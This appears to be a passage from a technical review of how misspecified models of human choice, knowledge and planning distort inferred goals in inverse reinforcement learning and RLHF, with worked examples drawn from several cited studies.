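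Repetition makes the error worse. If she overlooks the cheap pack on three trips, the robot's confidence in the wrong goal rises above 99.9%. The same could happen with an AI agent that doesn't use a tool because it doesn't know the tool exists.

An observer who leaves out a real option can instead miss a goal. If the shopper compares both packs and chooses the flashy one out of preference, but the robot thinks the shop had no other pack, the robot learns nothing about that preference.

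### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by comparing the agent's true choice set with the set the observer assumes. If the agent picks something outside the assumed set, the observer knows the assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on a safe default. Their five classes cover the cases in which the agent picks something inside the assumed set, so the choice doesn't reveal the error.

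The letter in a class's name shows where the best option lies, judged by what the agent really wants. In the A classes it is in both sets, and in the B classes it is only in the observer's. The number shows how the sets overlap:

- 1 means that the assumed set is only part of the true one.
- 2 means that the assumed set contains the true one and more besides.
- 3 means that each set contains something the other lacks.

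There is no class B1, because an assumed set that lies inside the true one cannot contain an option the agent lacks.

A small example shows how the classes differ. An agent that dislikes lava has two routes, one crossing 6 squares of lava and the other 10, and takes the one with 6. The observer assumes β = 1 and starts with two equally likely goals, one under which each square of lava is worth −1 and one under which it is worth +1. With the correct choice set, the observer concludes with probability 0.98 that the agent dislikes lava. The table gives the results for other assumed sets, along with the average harm that Freedman and colleagues measured for each class in a larger test.

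| Class | Lava squares on the assumed routes | Probability that the agent dislikes lava | Mean regret in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| A2 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.98 | −0.040 |
| A3 | 6, 8 | 0.88 | −0.001 |
| B2 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.87 | 0.228 |
| B3 | 4, 6 | 0.12 | 2.059 |

The larger test used four grids of 20 × 20 squares. Each square had between 0 and 1 units of lava, and one corner was the goal. The reward function had separate weights for lava, reaching the goal and each step spent in the grid. An episode lasted at most 35 steps. For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that was optimal under at least one candidate reward function. From this collection they randomly drew pairs of true and assumed choice sets, six pairs per class in each grid and 24 per class overall. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in the true set, and a simulated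 robot inferred the reward function from it.

Regret here is the true reward the robot loses by acting on what it learned with the wrong choice set rather than the right one. It can be negative, since an observer with false assumptions may happen to infer a reward closer to the true one.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Class B3 had a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, compared with maximums of 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. That one case accounts for half of the B3 average, and without it the mean would be about 1.07. The 24 random pairs are therefore too few to say how high B3's regret is on average, but they show that it can be very high.

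With a wrong set, the robot also tended to become more certain than it would have been with the right set in classes A1 and A3, and less certain in A2 and B2. In the peanut example, by contrast, an assumed set that is too large produces certainty. The direction of the error therefore depends on which options the observer adds or leaves out, as well as on the size of the set.

### How the inferred goal can reverse

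In the last row of the table, the observer concludes that the agent prefers lava, when in fact the agent avoids it. The agent took the route with 6 squares of lava because the only other route had 10. The observer doesn't know about the route with 10, so has no evidence that the agent avoids lava. The observer also wrongly believes that there was a route with 4, so the agent seems to have passed up a route with less lava.

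The agent seems to have taken the worse of the two routes in the assumed set. It would have taken that route with probability 0.12 if it disliked lava and 0.88 if it liked lava, so the observer concludes that the agent probably likes lava.

The class B2 observer also believes in the route with 4 squares, and is just as surprised that an agent that dislikes lava did not take it. But this observer knows about the route with 10. An agent that liked lava would almost certainly have taken that route, and would have chosen the route with 6 less than 2% of the time. Because the agent did not take the route with 10, the observer still gives a probability of 0.87 to the true goal.

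Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their grids. The simulated person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. When the robot assumed a class B2 set, it correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but wrongly inferred that they liked long routes, because the assumed set contained shorter routes with the same amount of lava. In the class B3 set, the chosen route was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted as much distance and lava as possible.

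The protection in class B2 requires the agent to have rejected something. If the peanut shopper would have preferred the cheap pack, her case belongs to B2, because the robot's set includes the one pack she noticed and another she would have liked better. But she had no rejected option that could correct the robot's inference, so the inferred goal is still reversed.

### When the errors cancel out

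The mean regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites. Freedman and colleagues explain this with a short proof. Suppose the agent would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. Let V(X) be the true reward the robot earns if it assumes the agent chose from X, and V(Y) the reward if it assumes Y. When X is the true set and the robot assumes Y, its regret is V(X) − V(Y). When Y is the true set and the robot assumes X, its regret is V(Y) − V(X). If the two situations are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

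Each case where this error misleads the observer is therefore matched by one where it helps by luck. Suppose that the agent that dislikes lava has only the 6-square route, but the observer thinks it also had the 10-square one. The observer becomes 98% sure that the agent dislikes lava, which is true, but the agent's behaviour gave no evidence for it. Similarly, the robot in the shop would be right about a shopper who did like flashy packaging, even if she had noticed nothing else.

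The proof assumes that the agent chooses its best option without error and would choose the same one from both sets. This excludes the shopper who would have bought the cheap pack if she had seen it. The proof also assumes that mistaking one set for the other is as likely as the reverse, and there is little reason to expect this in practice. A robot can often see everything on the shelf but cannot see what a person noticed, so it will overestimate the choice set more often than it underestimates it. Even when the conditions hold, the errors cancel only on average. The standard deviation of regret in A1 and A2 was 0.49, about twelve times the mean.

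### Assuming too many options

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large choice set. This makes class A2, where regret was slightly negative on average, more likely. It also makes B3 less likely, because a larger set is more likely to contain the options the agent rejected.

In their test of a realistic bias, on a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, on the theory that people take the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot treated the goal as one source of reward among several, and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never finished at the goal. The person demonstrated the best route that ended at the goal, which was long and went through lava. The robot took this as a rejection of the lava-free route and formed a badly wrong estimate of the reward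 function, with a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the average for class B2, to which the case belongs.

The assumed set was too large both here and in the peanut example, so assuming a large set is safer only in comparison with the mistake in B3. The evidence for the advice is also limited, because the main test used random choice sets, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and the goal test is a single case with a bias they wrote into the simulation. They propose that a robot could also look for implausible combinations of choice and choice set, and check its assumptions with the person. In the shop, it could ask whether she had seen the other pack.

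### Treating the choice set as unknown

Researchers who study travel have long faced the same problem, because a survey records the journey a person made but not the alternatives they had in mind. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Application to Short-Term Travel Decisions*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes the universal choice set, which contains every potential option, from the set that a particular person considers or has available. Someone may leave out an option because they are unaware of it. The chapter describes models that give a probability to each possible choice set, so that the observer does not have to commit to one. The probability of a choice is then an average over the sets C that the agent might have had:

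P(a | R) = Σ P(C) × P(a | R, C).

This makes the robot in the shop more cautious. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the shopper noticed only the flashy pack, her purchase makes it 87% sure that she likes flashy packaging, compared with 95% if it assumes she saw both packs. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it becomes only 65% sure. The difference is larger after repeated choices if a shopper who overlooks the cheap pack once overlooks it every time. After three trips, the robot that allows a 10% chance of this is 90% sure, and the robot that assumes she saw both packs is more than 99.9% sure.

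The observer still has to specify how likely each set is, and whether this depends on what the agent wants. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023), an economics paper, lets the sets that people consider vary in ways the researcher cannot see and differ between broad types of preference. Within a type, however, it assumes that what people consider is independent of their individual preferences. This may not be true in the shop, because a shopper who cares about price is more likely to look for a cheap pack. If she overlooked it, that is some evidence that she doesn't care much about price.

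An observer can also try to infer what an agent pays attention to. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan using only some of the objects on the road. Each driver weighs the benefit of attending to an object against the mental effort, and may also have a habit of ignoring a certain kind of object. A driver who tends to ignore ice will drive across it because the plan leaves out the risk of slipping.

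A test of whether ordinary IRL could explain this driver gave an observer 100 of the driver's journeys and the true rewards for reaching the destination and for hitting things. The observer assumed that the driver saw everything. It could adjust β and the rate of purely random actions, as well as the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. Even the best fit described the driver poorly. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. An observer who concluded that the driver liked ice would have been wrong about the goal and still predicted the behaviour badly.

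Banerjee and colleagues' method instead estimates drivers' habits of attention. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, it accurately estimated their tendencies to ignore ice and cones, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour reveals little about those habits. The method also takes the reward function as known, so it does not infer goals.

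### Options that are nearly the same

An observer who knows exactly which options the agent considered can still infer the wrong preferences if some of those options are nearly the same. Suppose an agent is indifferent between going left and going right around an obstacle, so it goes each way half the time. There is one path on the right and two almost identical paths on the left, which the agent uses equally often. An observer who lists three options sees the right path chosen 50% of the time and each left path 25%. As with the driver who decides at each turning, the observer infers a preference for the right path that the agent does not have, β(R_right − R_left) = ln 2. With ten near-identical paths on the left, the inferred gap would be ln 10, or about 2.30. More data would not correct the error, because the model fits these frequencies perfectly. The observer also could not tell from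 these choices whether the agent decides in stages, as the driver does, or regards the two left paths as one option.

The error comes from the fixed odds that Luce's choice axiom requires, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose an agent takes a left path and a right path equally often, and then a copy of the left path is added. Under IIA, the agent must still take the original two paths equally often, so it takes each of the three paths a third of the time. Adding the copy therefore makes it go left two thirds of the time instead of half.

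In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire illustrates the standard objection with a traveller who can go by car or by bus, with equal travel times. The model gives each option a probability of one half. If some of the buses are red and some are blue, and the model lists them separately, the probability of taking the car falls to one third, even though few people would stop driving because the buses changed colour.

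The mistake arises because the random-utility derivation assumes independent errors, so the red and blue buses each get their own draw. The traveller has two chances of a high draw for a bus and one for the car. With Gumbel errors and β = 1, the utility of the better of two equally valued buses has the same distribution as that of a single bus worth ln 2 more, which is the size of the spurious preference in the paths example. In reality, whatever makes someone like or dislike buses on a given day applies to both colours. Nested logit models allow for this by grouping similar options and letting them share part of their error.

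### Near-copies in preference data

The same problem affects RLHF, because many of the answers that people compare express the same idea. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a population in which 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. When people choose between one answer of each kind, 60% choose the more popular kind, and the model correctly gives it a higher reward. When they choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits evenly between its two. The three answers then get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices, and the model gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

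They tested this with answers from two OpenAI models to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. A reward model trained on the sets of four did worse than chance because it tended to give higher scores to the GPT-3.5 answers. In those sets, the 70% was split among three GPT-4 answers, so each was chosen only about 23% of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer at 30%.

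The experiment reported results for only one question. Most RLHF compares answers in pairs, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is much less pronounced in that case. Pairs do not remove the flaw entirely. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an answer can change the rewards that the standard method learns from pairs. The method fits one reward function to everyone's judgements and ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. When people disagree, that average depends on which other answers are in the data.

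Suppose that 40% of annotators prefer a description of Paris about romance to one about art, 75% prefer romance to food, and they are evenly split between art and food. Romance wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average and art wins 55%, so romance ranks first. Now add a second romance answer that is nearly identical to the first and ties with it. The average for romance falls to 55%, because it wins only half of its comparisons with the copy. The average for art rises to 56.7%, because it is now compared with two romance answers and wins 60% of the time against each. Art now ranks first, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

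Procaccia and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in a case study that used simulated annotators and descriptions of Paris. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest learned reward changed from romance to art. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split a weight between them. They prove that adding a near-copy has little effect on the rewards this method learns, and in the case study the rewards stayed roughly the same. They built the case study to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

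### Weighting options by similarity

Robots face an extreme form of the problem, because a robot arm can move along infinitely many paths and each has countless near-copies. *LESS is More* proposes a version of the Boltzmann model for such cases. It divides the strength of each option by the option's total similarity to everything in the choice set, including itself:

P(a) ∝ exp(R(a)) / Σ s(a, a′).

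Here s(a, a′) measures the similarity of two options. It is largest when they have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls towards zero as they differ. In the example of the three paths, suppose the similarity is 1 between a path and itself, 0 between left and right, and some number s between 0 and 1 for the two left paths. If all three have the same reward, the model predicts that the agent goes right with probability (1 + s)/(3 + s). This is one half when the left paths are identical (s = 1) and one third, as in the Boltzmann model, when they have nothing in common (s = 0).

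The paper tested this on people with an online task. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left route. Another group of 37 saw the same two routes plus two more on the right that were just as short. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the similarity-weighted model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, and its difference from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant, while its difference from the similarity-weighted prediction was not.

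With 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the result counts against the Boltzmann model but is only weak evidence that the new one is exactly right. It also shows how large the error in an inferred goal could be. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model to the second group would infer that the left route was worth 0.73 more than each of the right ones, in units where β = 1. For the first group, the observer would infer a difference of −0.10, a very slight preference for the right.

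Simulations then tested whether a better model of choice leads to better estimates of goals, using eight reward functions and 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of agent. Whether the agent followed the similarity-weighted model or the Boltzmann model, the observer who assumed the same model as the agent did better. The case for similarity weighting therefore depends on the evidence that people behave that way, which so far comes mainly from the small online task.

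The simulations also showed that an observer using the Boltzmann model learns too much from unusual demonstrations and too little from those with many near-copies, because the model treats the near-copies as good alternatives the agent could have chosen. In one case, two of the demonstrations passed close to an obstacle and the others kept well away from it. The two had many near-copies, so the observer gave them almost no weight and became confident that the agent wanted to avoid the obstacle. This was correct, but the observer would have been just as confident of the wrong goal if the misleading demonstrations had been the unusual ones.

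Finally, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. The inference program could not consider every path the arm might take, so it used a random sample as the choice set. The researchers repeated the inference with different samples to see whether the answer changed. When the program learned from one person's demonstration in the laptop task, the similarity-weighted model gave more consistent answers with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When it learned from all 12 people at once, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent answers at the smallest sample sizes. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the test measured only the consistency of the answers, not their accuracy.

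The remedy also requires the observer to know which options the agent regards as similar. *LESS is More* tested an observer who was unaware of two of the features that made paths similar for the agent. This observer still did better with the similarity-weighted model than with the Boltzmann model, though the paper reports this result cautiously. An observer can also make the opposite mistake, by grouping options that the agent sees as distinct. Suppose the two left paths look identical to the observer, but the agent regards them as separate options and takes each of the three paths a third of the time. The observer expects an indifferent agent to go right half the time, so he infers that the right path is worth ln 2 less than either left path, an error as large as before but in the opposite direction.

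## Failures of knowledge and planning read as preferences

An agent can consider every option, choose carefully and still bring about something it doesn't want. It may misunderstand how its controls work, or it may not have planned far enough ahead. An observer who overestimates the agent's knowledge or foresight will mistake the result for its goal.

Suppose an agent wants to reach either A or B, and an observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely. The agent picks the move that matches its goal 95% of the time. A move towards B always succeeds, but a move towards A slips and ends at B 60% of the time. The observer sees only that the agent arrives at B.

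An observer who assumes perfect control treats the arrival as a choice and gives goal B a probability of 95%. An observer who knows the slip rate calculates how likely the arrival is under each goal. An agent that wants B arrives there with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. An agent that wants A arrives there with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62. The probability of goal B is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.62), or about 61%.

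The two observers disagree more as they see more attempts. Suppose the agent wants A and, in ten attempts, reaches B six times and A four times, which is typical for this slip rate. The observer who assumes perfect control becomes 99.7% sure that the goal is B, while the one who knows the slip rate becomes 99.99% sure that it is A, because an agent that wanted B would reach A in only 2% of attempts.

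The observer could avoid this error by watching the agent's moves as well as where it ends up, since the agent nearly always steers towards A. But if the agent misunderstands its controls, the observer also has to know what the agent expected each move to do.

### False beliefs and short plans

An agent with a wrong transition function plans well, but from false beliefs about what its actions do. A novice sailor who thinks a boat turns the way you push the tiller will push it left to go left, and the boat will turn right. An agent with limited planning knows what each action does but doesn't follow the consequences far enough. Someone who leaves the house without their keys knows that the door locks behind them but doesn't think of it in time.

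Failures of knowledge and planning call for different kinds of help. Explaining how a tiller works solves the sailor's problem, but telling the poor planner that doors lock does not help him. The two failures also produce different behaviour. The sailor makes the same mistake at every turn until she learns how the tiller works. The poor planner goes wrong only when the trouble lies further ahead than he looks, and he may turn back once he is close enough to see it.

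Failures of knowledge and failures of planning can be hard to tell apart. People who know exactly how a system works may still plan with a simplified version of it, because the accurate version takes too much effort. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that this behaviour looks just like the result of a false belief.

### Estimating what a person thinks the controls do

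Reddy and colleagues propose a way to infer the goals of people who misunderstand their controls. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally given the transition function they believe in. The observer first watches the person do tasks with known rewards and looks for a transition function that would make those actions nearly optimal. The observer can then use that function to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

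Standard methods for learning a transition function use records of what each action led to. Here the observer needs to know what the person expected it to lead to, and only the choice of action gives evidence of that. Reddy and colleagues therefore use the maximum-causal-entropy model with an unknown transition function T:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

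Here T replaces the true transition function. Since the reward R is known, the algorithm can search for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable.

A single task is not enough to infer T. If the person always has to reach the top left corner, the observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same T has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some real action could have produced. This treats the person as having mixed up the controls, and it improved the estimates when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

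An estimate of T can replace the true transition function in ordinary IRL. A program can also use the estimate to help the person directly, without knowing their goal. For each command, the program works out what the person expected it to do and takes the action that actually has that effect. When the novice pushes the tiller left, the program would move it right.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled buttons, so that "left" might mean down. Standard IRL assumed that the user knew what the buttons really did, and it inferred the wrong rewards. It inferred accurate rewards when it instead used an estimate of T, the user's beliefs about what the buttons did. The algorithm had learned this estimate from 1,000 demonstrations per training task. Estimating the rewards and T together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating T first.

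In another simulation, the user steered a point towards a target with arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user acted as if they controlled speed and as if inertia did not exist. As a result, the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs, and with its help the user tended to go straight to the target.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game where players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Without assistance, they crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game with weaker forces.

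With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what players believed, because a player who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also have done better in a slower game. The study with people tested only assistance. The evidence that the method recovers an unknown reward function comes from simulated users who had the same kind of false belief that the method is designed to detect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) includes such false beliefs in a more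 general analysis of how modelling errors affect inferred rewards.

### Agents that plan a little, act and plan again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that know how their world works but do not plan all the way to the goal. The main example is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses one too early may lock itself out for good.

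In their model, the agent repeats three steps:

- It draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops thinking.
- It searches for a plan, using a rough estimate of the distance to the goal to decide which situations look promising. When the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last situation it considered.
- It carries out the partial plan, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

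The model keeps the exponential formula but applies it to the search. The agent is more likely to explore promising situations than unpromising ones, and it follows the resulting plan exactly. If the rough distance estimate ignores locked doors, an agent that wants a gem will tend to head straight towards it, even if this wastes a key.

To infer the goal, the observer keeps several hypotheses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan. This saves a lot of computation, because the observer never has to find the best solution for every possible goal.

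In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It picks up one key, ignores two others, uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. An observer with the planning model infers that the agent wants the blue gem as soon as it turns towards that door, and keeps that inference when the plan fails.

An observer using the Boltzmann model wrongly concludes that the red gem is the most likely goal, and still does after the agent gets stuck. In that model, the agent has worked out the whole maze, so it would have collected the other keys if it wanted the blue gem. Once the agent can no longer reach any gem, its later moves are all equally useless in the model, so they provide no further evidence about its goal.

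The preference for the red gem comes from discounting. Suppose one gem is 5 steps away and another is 20 steps away in the same direction, each worth 1, and the agent can only step forwards or backwards. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, an agent that wants the near gem steps forwards 65% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent that wants the far one. Stepping back adds two steps to the journey to either gem, but discounting means that this delay reduces the value of the far gem by less. Each step towards both gems therefore counts as evidence that the agent wants the nearer one.

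In another maze, the agent walks past a key it needs and later turns back for it. An observer with the planning model switches to the correct gem when the agent turns round, because fetching the key makes sense only if the agent wants that gem. The Boltzmann observer continues to favour the wrong gem, because it can attribute several backward steps to random error.

### How much better than the Boltzmann model?

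Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the models on four kinds of task, including the gem mazes, a game of spelling words with lettered blocks and a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions. The figures in brackets are the average probability it gave that goal.

| Task and number of goals | Planning model | Boltzmann, with help | Boltzmann, without help |
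|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 0.67 (0.62) | 0.86 (0.81) | 0.92 (0.79) |
| Gem mazes (3) | 0.74 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.42) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| Block words (5) | 0.91 (0.90) | 0.96 (0.45) | 0.56 (0.21) |
| Computer intrusion (20) | 0.87 (0.87) | 1.00 (0.53) | 0.05 (0.05) |

The Boltzmann observer without help did no better than guessing in the gem mazes and the intrusion task, mostly because there were too many situations for it to evaluate. The observer with help had advance access to the situations that agents would visit, which is impossible in practice but removes most of this difficulty. In all four tasks, it ranked the true goal first more often than the planning model did.

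The planning model gave the true goal a higher probability than the Boltzmann observer did in three of the tasks. Part of that advantage probably comes from the Boltzmann observer's low β of 1, which makes every move weak evidence. The test also favoured the planning model because the same model, with the same settings, had generated all the imperfect behaviour.

A third method treats a goal as less likely the more the agent's route exceeds the shortest one. It generally ranked true goals first more often than the planning model did, but it assumes that agents can always reach their goals, so it couldn't handle the failed plans. Most of the tasks did not allow permanent failure. The case for the planning model therefore rests mainly on its speed and on a few mazes chosen to show plans going wrong.

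In a small pilot study, human judgements about ten routes correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's. In a separate test, five people pursued goals that the researchers had assigned, and the planning model ranked the assigned goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in block words. All the recorded attempts succeeded, however, so this test doesn't cover inference from human failures.

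### Mistaken actions and mistaken goals

In this planning model, agents always do what they planned. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) add a small chance at each step that the agent does something else by accident, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. They also let an agent temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. Someone who wants to spell "pear" may have the wrong spelling in mind and build "paer" exactly as planned.

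When an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer", a Boltzmann observer infers that the agent is more likely to want "reap" than "pear", because "reap" is four block moves away and "pear" is six. The observer treats the misspelling as progress towards the closest word, so it gets the goal wrong. People who watched an animation of the stacking identified "pear" as soon as all four letters were stacked, and so did the model that allows for confused goals.

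The two experiments used data from 18 people for the gem mazes and 27 for block words. In one maze, the agent wanted the red gem but locked itself out by opening a door too early. People recognised its goal at that moment. The Boltzmann observer model instead gave more probability to the yellow gem, because it was the only one the agent could reach without a key.

Across all 16 gem animations, the full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87. The Boltzmann model best fitted people's judgements in these mazes with an inverse temperature of 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. To explain long mistakes, the model had to treat agents as very unreliable.

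Alanqary and colleagues also found cases where the Boltzmann model is good enough. It matched people slightly better than the full model did when agents in the mazes took a few accidental steps, and it did well on poor plans in block words, where agents had to undo only one or two actions. Random error is a reasonable account of a brief mistake, even one with a deeper cause such as poor planning, but it fails when the mistake lasts for many steps or can't be undone.

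Observers may be able to infer an agent's goal without identifying its mistakes. In the block words task, participants noticed 70% of mistakes and correctly identified accidental actions as accidental only 20% of the time, yet they were usually good at judging the goal. However, these experiments use human judgement about animated agents as the standard, and the researchers designed the animations around the kinds of mistakes in their own model.

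### What the observer needs to know

These methods replace one assumption about the agent with several others, and each needs information that behaviour in the new task does not provide.

| Method | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Estimating the agent's transition function | Behaviour on several tasks with known rewards, and the true transition function |
| Modelling short plans | A list of possible goals, a full description of the environment, the agent's usual search budget and its rough way of judging distance |
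| Adding mistaken actions and goals | All the information for short plans, plus the rate of each mistake and the goals that are easily confused |

The first method also works only if the person's beliefs stay the same. If players learn how the thrusters work during the known tasks, the estimate of their beliefs is out of date by the time the observer uses it. The planning models assume that the agent and observer share a correct description of the environment, so an observer using them would misinterpret the novice sailor's behaviour.

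An observer who doesn't know how far ahead an agent plans could try to measure it, but some tasks are useless for this. If every reward arrives after one step, agents that look one step ahead and three steps ahead behave identically. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose better tasks by simulating agents with different planning horizons and memory limits, then calculating how much an observer could expect to learn from each task.

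The tasks are branching trees in which an agent pays to reveal hidden rewards before it picks a path. The tree expected to give the most information did not always lead to the most accurate estimates, so no tree was best for every purpose. The observer knows the rewards in these tasks and could therefore use the tasks to calibrate a model of someone's planning before using that model to infer an unknown goal.

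In their road-crossing and highway study, Kim and colleagues inferred planning depth without a separate calibration stage with known rewards. They trained several simulated planners that shared one reward function but added up rewards over different numbers of steps, with a learned estimate of later rewards. They then worked out which mixture of planners best explained each person's actions in each situation. The inferred planning depths correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement, which suggests that the depths reflect something real about the participants.

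An observer may not have a list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) addresses this by representing a person's intention as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, a required order and physical constraints. This lets the observer consider goals that nobody listed in advance. The method tests each program by predicting what an imperfect planner would do with it, both when choosing the steps of a task and when moving through space.

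Even a correct general account of the agent may not be enough to predict its later behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derives bounds on what it could do in a new environment. An observer who sees only the agent's past behaviour can't make predictions narrower than those bounds.

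### Overestimating and underestimating ability

The observer in the opening example assumed perfect control and so mistook accidents for choices. Underestimating an agent's control leads to the opposite error. Suppose the agent wants B and its moves never slip. In ten attempts it goes to B eight times and, by choosing the wrong move, to A twice. An observer who wrongly believes in the 60% slip rate thinks slips could explain the arrivals at B but not those at A, and so gives little weight to the eight arrivals at B and much more to the two at A. This observer becomes 90% sure that the agent wants A, while an observer who assumed perfect control would be almost certain that it wants B.

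Misjudging an agent's planning ability can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a coin lies behind the first door in the maze and a gem lies behind a second, and the agent spends its only key on the first door. An observer who overestimates the agent's planning ability will infer that it wanted the coin, even if it wanted the gem and planned poorly. If the agent did want the coin and planned well, an observer who underestimates its ability may infer that it tried to get the gem and failed. When a language model fails a task, observers face the same question of whether it was unable or unwilling to succeed.

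Overestimating how much an agent plans may distort goal inference more than underestimating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their planning model with the wrong search budget. When agents considered 8 situations on average, the observer ranked the true goal first in 73% of the gem problems if it assumed the right budget, but in only 53% if it assumed a budget of 38. In block words, the same overestimate reduced accuracy from 80% to 70%. Underestimating had a smaller effect in block words. When agents considered 38 situations, accuracy was 87% with the right budget and 83% when the observer assumed 8.

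Ghosal and colleagues found a similar pattern for β, where overestimating agents' reliability did more harm than underestimating it. The planning results are less clear, because accuracy did not fall steadily as the assumed budget moved away from the true one, and some of the differences could be due to chance. The results also show only how often the observer ranked the true goal first, not which goals it inferred instead.

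## How much a small modelling error can distort the inferred goal

No behavioural model is exactly right, so an observer needs to know whether a small error in the model can make the inferred goal completely wrong. If it can, the observer can never be sure that a model is accurate enough. If the error in the goal instead stays in proportion to the error in the model, more accurate psychological models will steadily improve reward inference.

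Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues found that small modelling errors usually cause small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models lose their guarantees if the observer gets the discount factor even slightly wrong. Much of the difference comes from the range of goals each group allows the agent to have.

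### An agent built around the evidence

In Hong and colleagues' analysis, one or more numbers, written θ, describe the reward function. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's true policy and the assumed one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is zero when the model is exact. If an agent takes the better of two options 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is about 0.083.

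Hong and colleagues' first result is pessimistic. They prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is an agent whose policy is as close to the model as you like, in every situation and for every θ, but whose true θ the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the observer's estimate is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). When θ is near 0 the agent prefers low numbers, and when θ is near 1 it prefers high ones. An observer who assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational sees a single choice, very close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1.

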